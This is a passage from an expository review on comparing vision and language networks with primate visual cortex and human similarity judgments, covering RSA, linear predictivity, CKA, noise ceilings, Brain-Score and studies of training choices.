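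In one study, researchers generated thousands of small convolutional networks that differed in 57 settings, such as the number of layers and the size of the filters. For each network, they measured how accurately a simple classifier could sort objects using the network's outputs, and how well those outputs predicted activity in inferior temporal (IT) cortex. Classification accuracy and IT prediction correlated at 0.55 among 2,016 networks with randomly drawn settings, and at 0.78 among 2,043 networks found by searching for high classification accuracy. The best networks from that search predicted IT activity as well as the best networks from a search for high IT prediction.

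Yamins and colleagues then built a larger, four-layer network, selecting it for accuracy on a separate set of objects. Its top layer explained 48.5% of the explainable variance at the median IT site (a correlation of about 0.70), nearly twice as much as the best existing model. The layer below it best matched V4, at 51.7%. A hypothetical model given every object's category predicted IT much less well and explained almost nothing in V4, so IT cells' preference for certain categories doesn't fully explain the network's success.

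The V4 result is especially informative because the middle layers had been optimised only for their contribution to the top one. Later work has found the same order. *Inconsistencies between human and macaque lesion data can be resolved* describes it as a consistent finding, and reports that a network trained to classify objects predicted V4 best from a layer in its first half and IT best from a later one.

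At the same laboratory, Cadieu, Hong and colleagues (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks Rival the Representation of Primate IT Cortex*, used the same number of recording sites to study a different question, how well IT responses and network activations supported object recognition. They used 1,960 images that the monkeys had seen 47 times each. To make the comparison fair, they limited the networks to the same number of features as recording sites and added as much noise as the recordings had. AlexNet and a similar network from 2013 matched IT, while earlier models of the visual system fell well short. Networks that did well on this test also tended to predict IT responses better.

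### What each measure ignores

The two methods can lead to opposite conclusions from the same data. Suppose a brain area responds only to whether an object is alive, and a network has two units. The first unit outputs +1 for living things and −1 for everything else. The second outputs +10 for a grass background and −10 for sand. The test images show a dog and a ladder, each on grass and on sand.

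In the network, the two pictures of the dog are 20 units apart, while the dog and the ladder on grass are only 2 apart. The brain area responds identically to the two dog pictures and differently to the ladder. With ordinary distances, the RSA score is about −0.5, but linear predictivity is perfect because the regression can give the background unit a weight of zero.

RSA therefore measures which features a representation emphasises, while linear predictivity measures which features a weighted sum can recover from it. Linear predictivity only tests predictions from network to brain, so a layer that contained all of a brain area's features among thousands of unrelated ones would score as well as a layer that contained only the area's features, given enough data to fit the weights.

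RSA does not measure how information is spread over units, because rotating a representation leaves every distance unchanged. An area in which some cells respond to faces and others to tools can have the same matrix of distances as an area in which every cell responds to a mixture of the two. Linear predictivity also does not detect this difference in the network's units, because its weights can undo the mixing. Diedrichsen and Kriegeskorte (2017), in *Representational models*, regard the two approaches as complementary, since fitting individual responses shows what each response is tuned to and RSA describes the population as a whole.

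This difference affected the results of Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte (2014), *Deep Supervised, but Not Unsupervised, Models May Explain IT Cortical Representation*. They used RSA to compare 37 models with the human and monkey IT data from 2008. The best model, a deep convolutional network trained on over a million labelled images, fully explained the data only after they reweighted its features and added new combinations of them that separated animate from inanimate objects and faces from everything else. A summary from their Cambridge unit, MRC CBU's *Deep convolutional neural net model explains IT object representational space*, identifies the network as AlexNet and notes that its layers became steadily more similar to human IT from bottom to top.

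AlexNet thus had most of the necessary features, but in the wrong proportions, and later networks have the same shortcoming. *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict* reports that fitting weights to the features improved the match to human IT by 124%, and concludes that training on ImageNet does not readily produce the balance of features found in IT. The linear probes described earlier also fit weights to a network's features, but to match human similarity judgments. A high score after fitting calls for the same caution in both cases.

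The caution applies to one result in the 2014 study by Yamins and colleagues. Besides predicting single sites, they used RSA and found a match with IT close to the noise ceiling. But they computed the matrix they compared with IT from the responses predicted by the regression, not from the network's own activations. The match therefore provides little evidence about whether the unfitted network arranged the images as IT does. The test was demanding in another way, because it included object categories that were not used to fit the regression, and the match held for those too.

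### CKA and stricter mappings

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) is a close relative of RSA that machine-learning researchers often use to compare one network with another. They subtract each unit's average activation, and then compute the dot product of the representations of every pair of images, which gives one table K for the first system and another, L, for the second. CKA is the cosine similarity of the two tables:

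CKA = Σ K_ij L_ij / √(Σ K_ij² × Σ L_ij²)

CKA is 1 if one representation is a rotated or uniformly scaled version of the other, and 0 if they have nothing in common. In the example with the dog and the ladder, it is 0.01, but it would be 0.71 if the background unit took the values +1 and −1 instead of +10 and −10. Like RSA, CKA involves no fitting, so it is sensitive to the relative sizes of features.

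CKA can also reveal differences that don't show in a network's outputs. In *Traversing the Solution Space of Neural Networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation*, Huang, Ostrow and colleagues (2026) gradually changed the weights of trained vision transformers while keeping their outputs nearly the same. By the end, the representations differed more from the originals than those of separately trained networks with other architectures and training objectives did.

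Other measures fit a mapping, as linear predictivity does, but restrict what it can do. A rotation-only mapping finds the rotation Q that minimises

‖XQ − Y‖²

where each row of X holds the network's activations for one image and each row of Y holds the brain's responses. The mapping can turn the representation but can't stretch or shrink any direction in it, so the background in the example would still dominate.

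One-to-one matching is stricter still. It pairs each network unit with a single recording site and scores how similarly the two respond. Two systems with identical geometries can fail this test because their units mix the features differently. The method suits single-neuron recordings better than fMRI, because a voxel combines the activity of many neurons and there is no reason to expect any one unit to behave like it.

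*Only Brains Align with Brains* (Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues, 2026) describes criticism that both RSA and linear predictivity are too flexible to tell good models from bad ones. But a measure is too strict for models if two brains of the same species can't pass it, and no two people's recordings match site for site. The paper cites a proposal by Thobani and colleagues to judge measures by how well they relate one animal's brain to another's. In the paper's own tests, which used fMRI recordings of people watching videos, the best of 47 networks matched most brain areas as well as other people's brains did when scored by linear predictivity, but not when scored by RSA.

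### Brain-Score and the main visual datasets

In the early studies, each group tested its own selection of models on its own recordings. In 2018 Martin Schrimpf and colleagues introduced Brain-Score, a public platform that runs any submitted network through the same tests. It began with the ventral stream and still images. The original score averaged how well a network predicted recordings from V4 and from IT, and how closely its pattern of mistakes in recognising objects resembled people's. The platform later added tests for other visual areas and, in 2021, for language areas. Because the overall score is an average, two networks with the same score may match different areas.

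The table lists five of the visual datasets researchers now use most, with the number of images Gokce and colleagues give for each.

| Dataset | Method and species | Images |
|---|---|---|
| MajajHong2015 | Electrodes in V4 and IT, macaques | 3,200 |
| Natural Scenes Dataset | fMRI, people | 70,000 |
| THINGS fMRI | fMRI, people | 8,640 |
| THINGS MEG | MEG, people | 22,248 |
| THINGS macaque spiking data | Electrodes in V1, V4 and IT, macaques | 22,248 |

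MajajHong2015 comes from the laboratory that ran the 2014 macaque studies and uses the same kind of image, rendered objects on unrelated backgrounds. A network therefore can't use the background to identify the object. But the images look artificial and cover only eight categories.

In the Natural Scenes Dataset, eight participants each saw up to 10,000 photographs of everyday scenes over many sessions in an unusually powerful scanner. Most of the photographs were shown to only one participant, so the dataset is better suited to fitting a separate regression for each participant than to comparing participants.

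The THINGS recordings use the same collection of photographs as the odd-one-out choices. The MEG and macaque sets each have 12 photographs of every kind of object in the collection, and the fMRI set has 12 of each of 720 kinds. Researchers can therefore use the same kinds of object to test a network against human judgments, human brain activity and activity at single recording sites in monkeys. The human recordings come from few people, only three for fMRI, but each person was recorded for many hours. Two EEG datasets also use THINGS photographs.

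In large datasets, participants see most images once or a few times, because scanning time is limited and new images help more than repeats in fitting a regression. They see a small set of images many times so that researchers can estimate the noise ceiling. In THINGS fMRI, participants saw 100 images once in each of 12 sessions. One of the EEG datasets has 200 images shown 80 times each.

### Estimating the noise ceiling

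Averaging over repeated presentations reduces noise but doesn't remove it. Suppose that a site's repeatable response varies across images with variance σ_s², and that noise with variance σ_η² is added at each presentation. After n presentations, the noise in the average has variance σ_η²/n, and a perfect model's predictions would correlate with the average at

c = √[σ_s² / (σ_s² + σ_η²/n)]

With a signal variance of 1 and a noise variance of 6, the ceiling is 0.38 for a single presentation, 0.82 for 12 and 0.94 for 48. The ceiling depends on the experiment as well as the brain area, so raw scores from different datasets can't be compared directly.

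Researchers have to estimate the two variances from the repeats. In the split-half method, they divide the 12 presentations into two groups of six, average each group, and correlate the two averages across images. In this example, the correlation r would be 0.5. An average of six is noisier than an average of 12, so they apply the Spearman–Brown correction, 2r/(1 + r), which gives 0.67. The ceiling is the square root of 0.67, or 0.82.

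The other common method uses the variances directly. The average response has a variance of 1.5 across images. Of this, 6/12, or 0.5, is leftover noise, which researchers can estimate from the differences between presentations of the same image. The signal therefore accounts for 1.0/1.5, or 0.67, of the variance, and the square root is again 0.82.

The largest share of variance that a model could explain is 0.67, so the highest correlation it could reach is the square root of that, 0.82. *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores* (Maier, Gruaz and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that researchers often confuse the two and therefore publish inflated scores. Dividing a raw correlation of 0.55 by 0.67 instead of 0.82, for example, would raise the score from 0.67 to over 0.8.

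Some experiments repeat a stimulus only across people, as when 16 people each watch a film once. Researchers can then correlate each person's responses with the average of everyone else's, but that average is noisy, so the estimate tends to be too low. If they include the person in the average, the estimate tends to be too high, because the person's own noise is then on both sides of the comparison.

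Brain-Score has used a more elaborate procedure, which Schrimpf and colleagues introduced in 2021. Researchers use regression to predict one person's responses from those of a group of other people, just as they would from a network. They repeat this with groups of different sizes, fit a curve that levels off to the results, and take that level as the ceiling for an infinitely large group.

Maier and colleagues worked out mathematically what each of these methods estimates. They then checked the results on simulated recordings, for which they knew the true ceiling, and on three real datasets: fMRI from one THINGS participant, EEG from another, and fMRI of 16 people watching an episode of *Sherlock*. The results depended on whether the repeatable response was the same in every repeat.

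When it is, the standard methods work well. The split-half and variance methods gave nearly equal estimates on the real THINGS data and matched the true ceiling in the corresponding simulations, except for sites with weak signals and few presentations, where the estimates were too high. Random error sometimes makes the estimated signal variance negative. Researchers replace these negative values with zero but keep the values that are too high by chance, which raises the average.

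When the repeatable response differs between repeats, every method tends to underestimate the ceiling. For averaged responses, the error shrinks in proportion to the number of repeats. The two methods that compare a person with an average give estimates that are too low however many people take part. The Brain-Score procedure can reach the true ceiling in principle, but in the simulations its estimates levelled off well below it, partly because predicting from more people means fitting more weights to the same limited recording. Maier and colleagues suggest that underestimated ceilings may be why studies often report networks that score above the ceiling.

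Responses are bound to differ when the repeats come from different people, because brains vary in anatomy and organisation. They can also differ within a person, because EEG electrodes may sit in slightly different places from one session to the next and a picture may produce a different response once it is familiar. Nobody knows how large these effects are in the THINGS data. If they are substantial, those ceilings are too low as well, though 12 or 80 repeats would limit the error.

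A ceiling that is too low makes a network look better than it is. If the true ceiling in the earlier example were 0.92 rather than 0.82, the score would be 0.60 instead of 0.67. The order of two networks at the same site wouldn't change, but claims that a network has explained nearly everything that can be explained would be weaker. The ceiling can also be too high, because all the methods count slow drifts in the signal as part of the repeatable response if the drifts affect several repeats in the same way.

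When the estimated ceiling is only a lower bound, Maier and colleagues recommend reporting a range from the raw score to the score divided by that estimate, capped at 1. In the example, the range would be 0.55 to 0.67. They also point out that the right ceiling depends on the purpose. A model meant to predict one person's recordings should capture everything repeatable in them, including that person's quirks. A test of whether a model resembles brains in general should count only the responses that most people share, so its ceiling would be lower.

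## Which training choices bring vision networks closer to human similarity judgments?

Vision networks differ in architecture, size, training images and training objective. To find out which of these matter, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2022) scored more than 70 ready-made networks on the THINGS odd-one-out choices. Most earlier comparisons had used a dozen networks or fewer.

Networks that classify images more accurately are hardly any better at matching human similarity judgments. Across all the networks, ImageNet accuracy had a correlation of only 0.099 with zero-shot alignment and 0.222 with alignment after linear probing. The three-picture format doesn't explain these weak correlations. Muttenthaler and colleagues built a second three-picture test from CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs sorted into 20 broad classes. Two pictures came from one class, and the network had to pick out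 the third, which came from another. Scores on that test had a correlation of 0.70 with ImageNet accuracy.

### Changing one thing at a time

Ready-made networks usually differ in several ways at once, so Muttenthaler and colleagues also compared groups of networks that differed mainly in one respect. The table gives some of the networks' scores as percentages. Guessing would score 33.3% on the odd-one-out task, and the ceiling is 67.2%.

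| Network | Training | ImageNet accuracy | Zero-shot | After probing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet labels, standard objective | 76.9 | 50.9 | 56.0 |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet labels, cosine softmax | 77.9 | 52.8 | 56.7 |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet labels, penalty on large outputs | 77.7 | 47.7 | 54.2 |
| Inception-V1 | ImageNet labels, standard objective | 73.6 | 50.4 | 55.0 |
| NASNet-L | ImageNet labels, standard objective | 80.8 | 51.7 | 55.8 |
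| ResNet-50 | SimCLR, no labels | 69.7 | 47.3 | 56.4 |
| ResNet-50 | SwAV, no labels | 74.9 | 42.3 | 51.8 |
| ResNet-50 | RotNet, no labels | 54.9 | 39.8 | 50.8 |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet labels | 77.7 | 38.3 | 50.5 |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet-21K labels | 83.8 | 44.6 | 56.5 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | Pictures with captions | 83.9 | 46.7 | 60.6 |
| ViT-G/14 | Labels for three billion pictures | 89.0 | 53.9 | 61.2 |

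ResNet-50 is a convolutional network with 50 layers. Versions of it that differed only in their training objective had nearly equal ImageNet accuracy but very different zero-shot scores. The best used cosine softmax, which compares an image with each category by the angle between two vectors. This may help because the odd-one-out test also measures angles. A version trained with label smoothing, a common technique that trains a network to assign slightly less than 100% probability to the correct label, was among the worst at 45.8%.

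Architecture made almost no difference. NASNet-L was seven percentage points more accurate on ImageNet than Inception-V1, a much older design, but matched human judgments only about one point better. Size didn't help either. ResNets with 50, 101 and 152 layers, trained the same way, all scored about 56% after probing.

Among self-supervised networks, the contrastive ones, SimCLR and MoCo-v2, did best, scoring 47% to 48%. SwAV and Barlow Twins, which learn to match two views of a photograph without pushing other photographs away, scored about 42% even though they were better classifiers. RotNet, which learns to tell how far a picture is rotated, and Jigsaw, which learns to put shuffled pieces back in order, scored about 40%. SimCLR and MoCo-v2 stayed ahead after probing, rising to 56% while the others rose to between 50% and 52%. Pushing different photographs apart therefore seems to help,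 but these networks came from different sources, so other details of their training may have contributed.

### More data, up to a point

ViT-B/16 gained about six points, with or without probing, when trained on ImageNet-21K, a larger version of ImageNet with far more categories. A larger transformer, ViT-L/16, gained nothing after probing. The image-text networks and ViT-G/14, a giant classifier trained on about 30,000 categories, scored highest and had much larger training sets.

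The choice of measure matters a lot for CLIP. Its ViT-L/14 version scored four points below an ordinary ResNet-50 when tested zero-shot, but more than four points above it after probing. CLIP evidently contains more of the information people use to judge similarity, but its raw similarities don't give that information enough weight.

All the image-text networks, and ViT-G/14, scored between about 60% and 61.5% after probing, although the image-text training sets ranged from 400 million to 6.6 billion pictures. VICE, which learns directly from the human choices, scored about 64%. Muttenthaler and colleagues concluded that even larger datasets were unlikely to close the gap and that networks might need another form of supervision.

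EcoSet is a collection of natural photographs designed partly to bring networks closer to human perception than ImageNet does. But networks trained on EcoSet matched human judgments less closely than ImageNet networks of the same design. After probing, AlexNet scored 51.3% when trained on EcoSet and 53.8% when trained on ImageNet. The survey included only three EcoSet networks, so this is weak evidence about ecological datasets in general, but it shows that choosing training images for this purpose doesn't guarantee a closer match.

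Image generators show that an enormous dataset isn't enough either. Stable Diffusion was trained to remove noise added to pictures from LAION-5B, which contains billions of captioned pictures. *An analysis of human alignment of latent diffusion models* (Linhardt, Morik and colleagues, 2024) tested three versions on THINGS. The best layers scored only 43.3% to 45.5% zero-shot, about the same as self-supervised networks trained on ImageNet alone. A linear transformation fitted to human choices raised the scores, but they remained below those of the image-text networks. Both kinds of network learn from huge numbers of captioned pictures, so the difference probably comes from their training tasks. CLIP is trained to match pictures with their captions, whereas a generator is trained to restore visual detail.

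Text did help the generators in one situation. When Linhardt and colleagues added heavy noise to a picture, alignment fell unless they also supplied the object's name. This is not surprising, since with enough noise the name is nearly all the information the network has.

### Overall scores hide differences between concepts

Muttenthaler and colleagues also sorted the triplets by the VICE dimension that best explained the human choice. For vehicles, the best zero-shot networks were ResNets with cosine softmax, and image-text networks were among the worst. For an animal dimension, image-text networks did well and ImageNet networks were the worst. After probing, image-text networks and ViT-G/14 led on almost every dimension, with an especially wide lead on sports objects. ImageNet networks made many mistakes on sports triplets even when VICE predicted that nearly everyone would agree, while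 networks with larger training sets made almost none.

The broad findings about training objective, data, architecture and size also held on two datasets in which people arranged pictures on a screen, so they are not specific to the odd-one-out task.

### Eight classes instead of a thousand

Mehta and Bonner (2026), in *Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models*, trained networks to sort ImageNet photographs into as few as two classes. They did this because children learn broad distinctions, such as animate and inanimate, well before they can name specific kinds of object. By contrast, earlier researchers who wanted brain-like networks had for years been moving towards finer distinctions, from telling categories apart to telling individual photographs apart.

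They took the labels from an existing network, usually CLIP or AlexNet. First, they computed its representation of all 1.26 million photographs and scaled each one to length 1. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which the representations vary most, then the direction at right angles to it that captures most of the remaining variation, and so on. Photograph i, with representation x_i, has a score on component j of

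z_ij = (x_i − μ) · v_j

where μ is the average representation and v_j is the direction of the component. Each component splits the photographs at the median score. A photograph above the median gets a 1 and any other gets a 0, so one component gives two classes, two give four and three give eight. If a photograph is above the median on the first and third components and below it on the second, its code is 101, which is class 5 in binary.

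When the components come from CLIP, the first separates natural things from manufactured ones, and the second runs from big cats to fruit on branches. With eight classes, each class contains about 94,000 to 221,000 very varied photographs.

Mehta and Bonner then trained networks from random starting weights to predict these labels. Their main network resembled AlexNet. They trained it on 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 classes, and on the usual 1,000 categories for comparison, keeping the photographs and every other setting the same. They repeated each run with three random starts.

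The study scored the networks with RSA, without fitting any weights, and chose each network's layer using separate images. The brain data were fMRI responses from eight people viewing 907 photographs from the Natural Scenes Dataset, and recordings from two macaques viewing 5,000 THINGS images. For human judgments, the study used the 66 dimensions that Hebart and colleagues had derived from the THINGS choices.

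In the higher areas of the human ventral stream and in macaque IT, networks trained to distinguish as few as eight classes matched or beat the 1,000-class network. Training made little difference in early visual areas, and the untrained network was the best match in macaque V1. Coarse labels gave no clear advantage when Mehta and Bonner compared the networks with the human data using linear predictivity, which can reweight features, instead of RSA. The coarse networks came close to the 1,000-class network with eight classes and matched it by 32.

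The gain on human judgments was larger. The eight-class network matched people much better than the 1,000-class network, and it was closer to them on 82% of the concepts in THINGS. The average improvement was largest for living things and smallest for clothing and parts of the body. ResNet-50, ConvNeXt (a newer convolutional network) and a vision transformer also matched people at least as well when trained on coarse labels as on the full set of categories, though Mehta and Bonner trained each only once per condition.

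The coarse network scored higher than the 1,000-class network reduced to its leading principal components whenever three or more components were kept. The coarse networks therefore differed from the ordinary one by more than a loss of detail, which would have given similar scores.

All these networks used label smoothing, which had lowered ResNet-50's score by about five points in the 2022 survey, so the 1,000-class network may have been a weak baseline. But a weak baseline is unlikely to explain the whole gain, because the eight-class network also outscored ready-made copies of AlexNet and VGG-16, which predate label smoothing.

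### What beating CLIP and DINOv3 means

The eight-class network also outscored every other ready-made network in the comparison, including DINOv3, a large self-supervised network, and two versions of CLIP. It did so even though it is small and was trained on only about a million photographs. But Mehta and Bonner didn't test whether these differences were statistically significant.

Mehta and Bonner compared raw similarities, without fitting a probe to the human judgments. In 2022, CLIP had already scored lower than much simpler networks on raw similarities and overtaken them only after probing. Mehta and Bonner's result therefore shows that coarse training gives more weight to the distinctions people use, but not that the eight-class network contains more of the relevant information than CLIP.

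The second is that random THINGS triplets mostly test broad distinctions, which suits a network that has learned broad classes. Mehta and Bonner accept that human vision also needs finer distinctions than a network can learn from eight classes, and suggest training on broad classes first and narrower ones afterwards.

### How much of the gain comes from CLIP?

Because CLIP supplied the best labels, the new networks might have inherited its knowledge. An eight-class label carries at most three bits of information, but the boundaries between the classes reflect what CLIP learned from 400 million captioned pictures. This also complicates the finding that networks trained on coarse classes with only 10,000 photographs matched human judgments better than a 1,000-class network trained on about a million, because the coarse labels came from CLIP and the principal components that defined them came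 from the whole collection.

Mehta and Bonner also trained networks on labels from AlexNet, a supervised vision transformer and DINOv3. These networks all matched human similarity judgments better than the 1,000-class network did, except those trained on DINOv3 labels with only two or four classes. DINOv3 learned without captions or category labels, so the effect doesn't depend on captions.

They also defined eight classes by hand from three distinctions that matter in the human visual system: natural or artificial, small enough to hold or larger, and indoor or outdoor. A language model assigned each of the 1,000 ImageNet categories to a class by its name, and the researchers checked the results. A network trained on these eight classes matched the human ventral stream as well as the 1,000-class network did, and it matched human judgments better. The network trained with CLIP labels did slightly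 better on both.

The last set of labels came from WordNet, a database that arranges English nouns in a hierarchy from general to specific. Networks trained on these labels needed more classes to beat the 1,000-class baseline. They matched human judgments better than the baseline with 10 or more classes, but matched ventral stream activity better only with 57.

Handmade classes produced a similar effect, so CLIP explains some of the advantage but not most of it. Coarseness alone isn't enough, however. When Mehta and Bonner applied the same procedure to raw pixels, the classes reflected patterns of colour and brightness, and the resulting networks matched the higher visual areas less well than an untrained network did. The successful labels all group photographs by meaning. Every source of such labels except DINOv3 relied on human categories or descriptions at some point, so the experiment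 doesn't show how a child's brain might learn these broad classes.

### Learning to learn new categories

Demircan, Binz and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-learning as a principle for human-like visual representations*, started from the fact that people use the same representations for many purposes. For example, an apple can matter because it is red, because it is a fruit or because it is part of a game someone has just explained. The researchers therefore trained networks to learn new categories quickly, an approach called meta-learning, or learning to learn.

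The training tasks required thousands of categories, which came from applying a sparse autoencoder to CLIP's representations. A sparse autoencoder is a network that re-expresses a representation as a much longer list of features, only a few of which are active for any image. Many of the features correspond to recognisable concepts, such as small animals or things made of fabric. Each of the 7,251 training tasks was to tell whether an image activates a particular feature and how strongly, with a different feature for each task.

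In each episode, a small transformer received a series of 120 photographs from a single unidentified task. It predicted the answer for each photograph and received the correct answer along with the next photograph, so it could succeed only by inferring the category from earlier photographs and their answers. An existing network, which stayed fixed, turned each photograph into a representation, and a trainable matrix transformed that representation before it entered the transformer.

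After training, Demircan and colleagues discarded the transformer and kept the matrix. They multiplied the original representations by it and compared the result with human judgments. The method is close to a linear probe, except that the matrix comes from learning new categories rather than from human choices.

They applied it to CLIP, DINOv3, the image-text network SigLIP2 and MAE, a self-supervised network that learns to fill in missing parts of a picture. The matrix improved predictions of the THINGS choices for all four. It also helped on Levels, a set of 123,043 odd-one-out choices among ImageNet pictures. Some of these triplets compare pictures from a single category, which tests fine distinctions that random THINGS triplets mostly miss. The result was unclear only for CLIP on single-category triplets.

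Demircan and colleagues then looked at two experiments in which people had learned hidden rules from feedback. In one, 91 people learned to sort pictures into two categories. In the other, 82 learned which of two pictures would earn a bigger reward. A simple learning program that used the new representations predicted people's sorting choices better for all four networks, but it predicted their reward choices better only for MAE and DINOv3.

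Demircan and colleagues tested whether the gains came from learning to learn or only from training on thousands of meaningful tasks. They trained another version on the same tasks but gave it a separate output for each one, so it never had to infer the task. The meta-learned version predicted human behaviour better in most comparisons. The exceptions were Levels triplets from a single category for MAE and CLIP, and reward learning for MAE and SigLIP2.

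Tasks based on CLIP's raw activations, or on features from a middle layer that respond more to textures and parts of objects, gave smaller gains in behaviour than the main set. Some of this difference may be because these sets had only 768 and 499 training tasks, respectively, compared with 7,251 in the main set.

On the THINGS fMRI data, which come from three people, the matrix improved predictions in all the higher areas tested, including those that respond selectively to faces, bodies, objects and scenes. It also beat the version with separate outputs in every one of these areas. Unlike with the behavioural data, no type of task was consistently better.

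In the brain result, meta-learning seems to have improved the balance of what a network already represents. The matrix can't have added information, because any weighted sum of the transformed features is also a weighted sum of the original ones. It can only have made useful features larger, and ridge regression favours larger features because they need smaller weights. Since all the tasks came from CLIP, some of the improvement in the other three networks may also reflect the concepts that CLIP had learned. Demircan and colleagues acknowledge this dependence on CLIP.

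### Asking a model instead of reading its activations

Researchers can give commercial language models the odd-one-out task, even though they often can't see inside them. In *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, Du, Fu and colleagues (2024) gave two models the same 4.7 million triplets that people had judged. Gemini Pro Vision 1.0 received the photographs. ChatGPT-3.5 couldn't process images, so it received each object's name and a short description.

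They then analysed the models' choices with SPoSE, keeping 66 dimensions for each model to match the number found in people. The dimensions predicted 63.4% of Gemini's own choices in new triplets and 56.7% of ChatGPT's, against ceilings of 73.8% and 65.1%. These figures don't measure how often the models agreed with people.

Many of the models' dimensions resembled human ones. At least one human dimension correlated at more than 0.4 with 42 of Gemini's 66 dimensions and 31 of ChatGPT's 66. All three sets had dimensions for animals, food, vehicles and electronics. The models also made narrower distinctions than people did, with separate dimensions for categories such as vegetables, livestock and headwear.

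Neither model had dimensions for particular colours such as red, white or black, which people do use. The method may partly explain this for ChatGPT, because a general description of an object doesn't say what colour it is in the photograph. Du and colleagues found that a language model came closer to people when it was given descriptions of the actual pictures. But this can't explain the missing colours in Gemini, which was given the pictures themselves and had some dimensions for shape and texture.

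*Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) found a similar gap with a different method, comparing models with people on about 4,442 words. In an earlier version of that study, *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023), GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 matched people well on qualities such as emotion but less well on those involving the senses or movement. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5, and its gains were associated with its additional training on images.

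The similarities implied by a model's choices can also differ from those computed from its activations. Du and colleagues tested this with Qwen2-VL, an open multimodal model, using 48 objects. The similarities implied by its choices correlated with human similarities at 0.70, while the cosine similarities between its image features correlated at 0.42. The image features came from the part of the model that processes pictures, before the language part, so the two figures describe different stages. For Llama 3.1, a text-only model, the two methods gave nearly the same result, 0.51 and 0.49. Scores from choices and scores from activations therefore shouldn't go in the same ranking.

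ChatGPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0 are now several generations old. The more recent *Aligned Machine* (2026), a November benchmark, tested embedding models, which turn text, or both text and images, into representations for search and recommendation. It found only moderate agreement with human comparisons. Among models of the same type, agreement depended more on the kind of comparison than on the model. Because the benchmark covers embedding models, it doesn't show how today's leading chat models would do on THINGS.

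### Where the findings agree

*Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (Mahner, Lam and colleagues, 2026) is the largest check on these conclusions, covering 162 vision networks. It broke each network's similarities among 22,248 THINGS photographs into 50 dimensions and measured how consistently each dimension recurred in the other networks. The widely shared dimensions mostly captured kinds of object, while people could not interpret 78% of the least shared ones. Networks with more widely shared dimensions predicted human odd-one-out choices better (a correlation of 0.76) and macaque IT activity better (0.74).

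Architecture, size and ImageNet accuracy had no reliable effect on how widely shared a network's dimensions were. This fits the 2022 survey and Mehta and Bonner's results with four architectures. The evidence consistently indicates that a larger size or more modern architecture doesn't by itself bring a network closer to human similarity judgments.

The evidence on the training objective is less clear. Mahner and colleagues concluded that no single training choice explains which networks share more dimensions, but some of their comparisons included few networks. For example, contrastive networks had much more widely shared dimensions than other self-supervised networks, but with only ten networks the difference wasn't statistically significant. The task did have a clear effect in a set of ResNet-50s trained on different tasks with the same pictures. Recognising objects gave the most widely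 shared dimensions and removing noise gave the least, which fits Stable Diffusion's poor scores. Together with the coarse-label and meta-learning experiments, this suggests that an objective helps when it makes a network group pictures by what they show.

The effect of training data is the hardest to isolate, because the networks with the largest training sets also tend to have different objectives and designs. Mahner and colleagues found no difference between ImageNet and ImageNet-21K in how widely shared the dimensions were, but the 2022 survey found that some transformers were better aligned when trained on the larger set. Large and varied datasets seem to give networks more of the information that people use, as the probed scores show. Whether a network's own similarities reflect that information depends more on the task it has learned.

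## Which training choices bring vision networks closer to visual cortex?

Colin Conwell and colleagues (2024) tried to separate the effects of architecture, training objective and training images on how well networks match visual cortex. They compared ready-made networks under matched conditions, using human fMRI recordings. According to the summary in *Do Vision Model See Like the Brain?* (Baghel, Dwivedi and colleagues, 2026), convolutional networks and transformers matched the ventral stream about equally well when trained the same way, and the objective and the images had more influence than the architecture. *What Makes Linguistic Representations Good Models of High-Level Visual Perception* (Bavaresco, Klarić and colleagues, 2026) reviews the same field and ranks the images as more influential than the objective.

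Earlier studies had also found that architecture matters little. *What can 5.17 billion regression fits tell us about artificial models* (Conwell et al., 2021) tested 72 networks on 16 regions of the human visual system, and even networks without convolution scored much like the others. *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict* reports that nine architectures gave equally good predictions once they had been trained and weights had been fitted to their features.

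Baghel and colleagues found that architecture does matter in the deepest layers. They used every layer of eight networks to predict the EEG responses of ten people to 200 photographs. Convolutional networks and transformers predicted the responses about equally well from their early layers, but the convolutional networks' predictions became much worse in the deepest layers, while the transformers' did not. Conwell and colleagues scored each network by its best layer for each brain area, so their scores would not show this difference.

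In a control experiment by Baghel and colleagues, MoCo-v1, which has the same architecture as ResNet-50 but learns without labels, performed almost identically to it, with correlations of 0.673 and 0.670. This result gives little support to their suggestion that learning to classify makes convolutional networks discard information in their late layers. The way these networks pool information across the image may be a better explanation, because the transformers' advantage depended on keeping a separate representation for each patch of the image.

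Chen and Bonner (2025), in *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, offer a reason so many designs score alike. They compared networks with different architectures, tasks and training data, and found that the dimensions that best matched human fMRI data were those most networks shared. Reducing each network to fewer than ten of these shared dimensions had little effect on its representational similarity to the brain. If most of the match comes from features that nearly any network learns from natural images, changing the design can't change the score much.

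### What happens with more computing power

Gokce and Schrimpf (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*, avoided the uncontrolled differences between ready-made networks by training over 600 networks themselves. They used standard convolutional networks and transformers in several sizes, a recurrent network called CORnet-S, and 33 versions of ResNet-18 with altered width or depth. The networks learned to classify pictures from ImageNet or EcoSet, using anywhere from one picture per category to the full dataset.

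Gokce and Schrimpf then scored each network on Brain-Score tests for V1, V2, V4 and IT, which measure linear predictivity, and on one test of behaviour. The behavioural test compares patterns of confusion between objects, such as how often a network and a primate mistake one kind of animal for another. It doesn't involve similarity judgments. To obtain each network's answers, they fitted a classifier to its activations using 2,160 labelled images and tested the classifier on 240 others.

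They summarised the results with two curves:

behavioural alignment = 1 − 1.4C^−0.06

neural alignment = 0.48 − 0.55C^−0.16

C is the number of arithmetic operations used in training, divided by 10¹³. The first number in each formula is the limit the score approaches as C grows, and the exponent sets how quickly it does so. The table shows the curves' predictions.

| C | Operations in training | Behavioural alignment | Neural alignment |
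|---|---|---|---|
| 10³ | 10¹⁶ | 0.08 | 0.30 |
| 10⁶ | 10¹⁹ | 0.39 | 0.42 |
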